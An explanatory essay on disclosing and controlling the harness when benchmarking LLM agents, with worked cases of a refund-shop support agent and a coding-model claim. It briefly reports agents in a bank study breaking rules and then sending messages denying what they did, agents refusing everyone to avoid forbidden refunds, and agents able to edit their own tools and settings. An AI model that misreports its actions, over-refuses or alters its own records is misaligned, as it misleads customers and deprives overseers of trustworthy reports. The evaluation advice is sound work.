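*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every benchmark submission include a harness card with seven layers. The last column describes the full harness from the paper's own nine-score experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, what it can access, limits on time and steps | Isolated containers, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
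| Tool | Tools, their descriptions and error messages | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval and memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved items |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries, delegation and stopping rule | Three attempts after a failure, return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
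| Verification | Checks on the agent's output and progress | Self-checks, output validation, detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted actions |

The card makes a result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make two scores comparable. The minimal and full harnesses in that experiment differ in about twenty settings, and you couldn't tell from two cards which ones mattered. The card also doesn't stop a company from trying many harnesses and reporting only the one that scored best.

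Locking one harness for everyone removes these problems, but the result applies only to that harness, which may suit some models better than others. Locking the harness also gives no credit for improvements to harnesses. The paper accepts two ways of comparing models, locking the harness or varying it in a planned grid, and calls for a card in both cases.

I would therefore not treat disclosure as a substitute for control. A leaderboard that ranks models should lock the harness, preferably running every model in several locked harnesses. A leaderboard that ranks systems should let developers choose their harnesses and require a card. Zhu and colleagues also recommend separate tracks. They suggest running some of the same candidates on both the old and new versions of a benchmark to check whether the scores are comparable.

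Getting people to fill in cards may be difficult. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, acknowledge that companies may regard the design of a harness as a trade secret. They suggest publishing a description without the source code or private prompts, and letting authorised auditors check the details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave agent benchmarks an average disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for classical benchmarks. It found omissions but no false statements, and suggested that the evaluation software should produce the disclosures automatically.

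### Replacing the model in a support agent

Suppose the refund shop is considering replacing model A with model B. It only needs the result to hold for its own agent, so it can test both models in its current harness. But it wrote its current prompt for model A, so it should also write a version for model B and test each model with both prompts. The new prompt might help model A just as much as model B, in which case the shop could keep model A.

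The shop should improve the prompt on one set of past requests and test it on another, as in METR's elicitation guidelines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) calls failing to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance from a model. The guide formally covers automated tests of models and leaves agents to other documents, but this advice applies to agents too.

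Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators of whole systems to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters, memory and session history. Evaluators must also isolate the test from live services so that the shop doesn't send real refunds. Since there is rarely a universal pass mark, the institute suggests comparing the system with its previous version and listing failures that are unacceptable whatever the average score. For the shop, the previous version is the agent with model A, and the list of unacceptable failures should include paying a thief.

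The shop should check what the agent did, not just what it told the customer. In 26% of rule violations in Huyut's bank, the agent sent a message denying the action it had just taken. The shop should also count forbidden refunds and wrongly refused refunds separately, because an agent could avoid every forbidden refund by refusing everyone.

Suppose the shop runs the old and new versions on the same 400 requests. The new version handles 40 requests that the old one got wrong, and fails on 20 that the old one got right. The gain is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 9. If the shop ignored the pairing and compared only the success rates (say 80% and 85%), the interval would run from just below zero to about 10, which could change its decision.

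If the new version performs better and passes the safety tests, the shop can install it and keep the test for the next update. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly proposes that assessments of deployed agents expire after a material change.

### A claim to be better at coding

When two models are tested in different harnesses, the gap between their scores may have nothing to do with the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That is a difference of 9.5 points, while the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness.

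The laboratory has to decide whether it is claiming that its coding agent is better or that its model is better. The claim about the agent requires a comparison of the two companies' finished agents on the same tasks, with the same limits on time and cost. The claim about the model requires testing both models in the same harnesses. The laboratory's own harness, the rival's and an independent one would be a reasonable choice, giving six combinations of model and harness.

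If the new model clearly leads in all three, the claim is well supported for that kind of coding. If it leads only in the laboratory's own harness, the laboratory should claim only that its model is better in that harness. If it leads in every harness except the rival's, the claim should include the exception. The scoring must be the same in every harness. The prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, but then the rival's model needs as much tuning as the laboratory's.

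The laboratory also needs enough tasks. If the 84 tasks in OpenGameEval can detect a gap of about 9 points, detecting a 3-point lead would take about nine times as many similar tasks. A general claim about coding also needs several kinds of task, because fixing bugs in existing projects is only one kind of coding.

### Trained harnesses, hidden prompts and changing memories

A model can't always be cleanly separated from its harness. Gertler and colleagues point out that companies train models to work with particular harnesses. That training changes the weights, so its effect belongs to the model, but the benefit may appear only in the matching harness. A test in another harness may then mostly measure how compatible the model is with that harness.

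No harness is neutral in this situation. *When Agents Fail* crosses four models with four general-purpose harnesses and reports certain matched pairs, such as GPT-5.5 with Codex, separately as complete systems. This is sensible. A buyer who will use the matching harness should look at the result for that pair, while a buyer with a different harness should give more weight to the results from the general-purpose harnesses.

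A company that hosts a model may change it under the same name, add a system prompt that the evaluator can't see, filter requests before they reach the model, or change the software that runs it. Zhu and colleagues note that a scorer that checks only the final answers may count a blocked request as the model's failure. The evaluator should log blocked requests separately, report the provider as well as the date, and alternate between candidates so that a change in the service affects them equally. The result then applies to the service during that period. That is enough for the shop if it will use the same service, but testing the model alone would require access to the weights.

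Agents that remember earlier customers are harder still to evaluate, because they change as they serve more customers. Even harmless memories can matter. In Huyut's bank, adding 80 benign entries of customer history raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%.

To measure how good the agent is now, an evaluator can restore the same saved memory before every task. To measure how the agent develops, the evaluator has to run whole sequences of tasks and count each sequence as one case. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests the memory of coding agents, treats 180 results from 60 sequences as a sample of 60.

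Gertler and colleagues recommend recording what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start and end of each run, and any important changes in between. The record should be stored where the agent can't alter it, since some agents can edit their own tools and settings. Even a perfect record of one agent handling 1,000 refunds with a growing memory covers only one series of customers. To learn whether such agents usually improve with experience, the shop would have to start several copies with the same memory and give each a different series.
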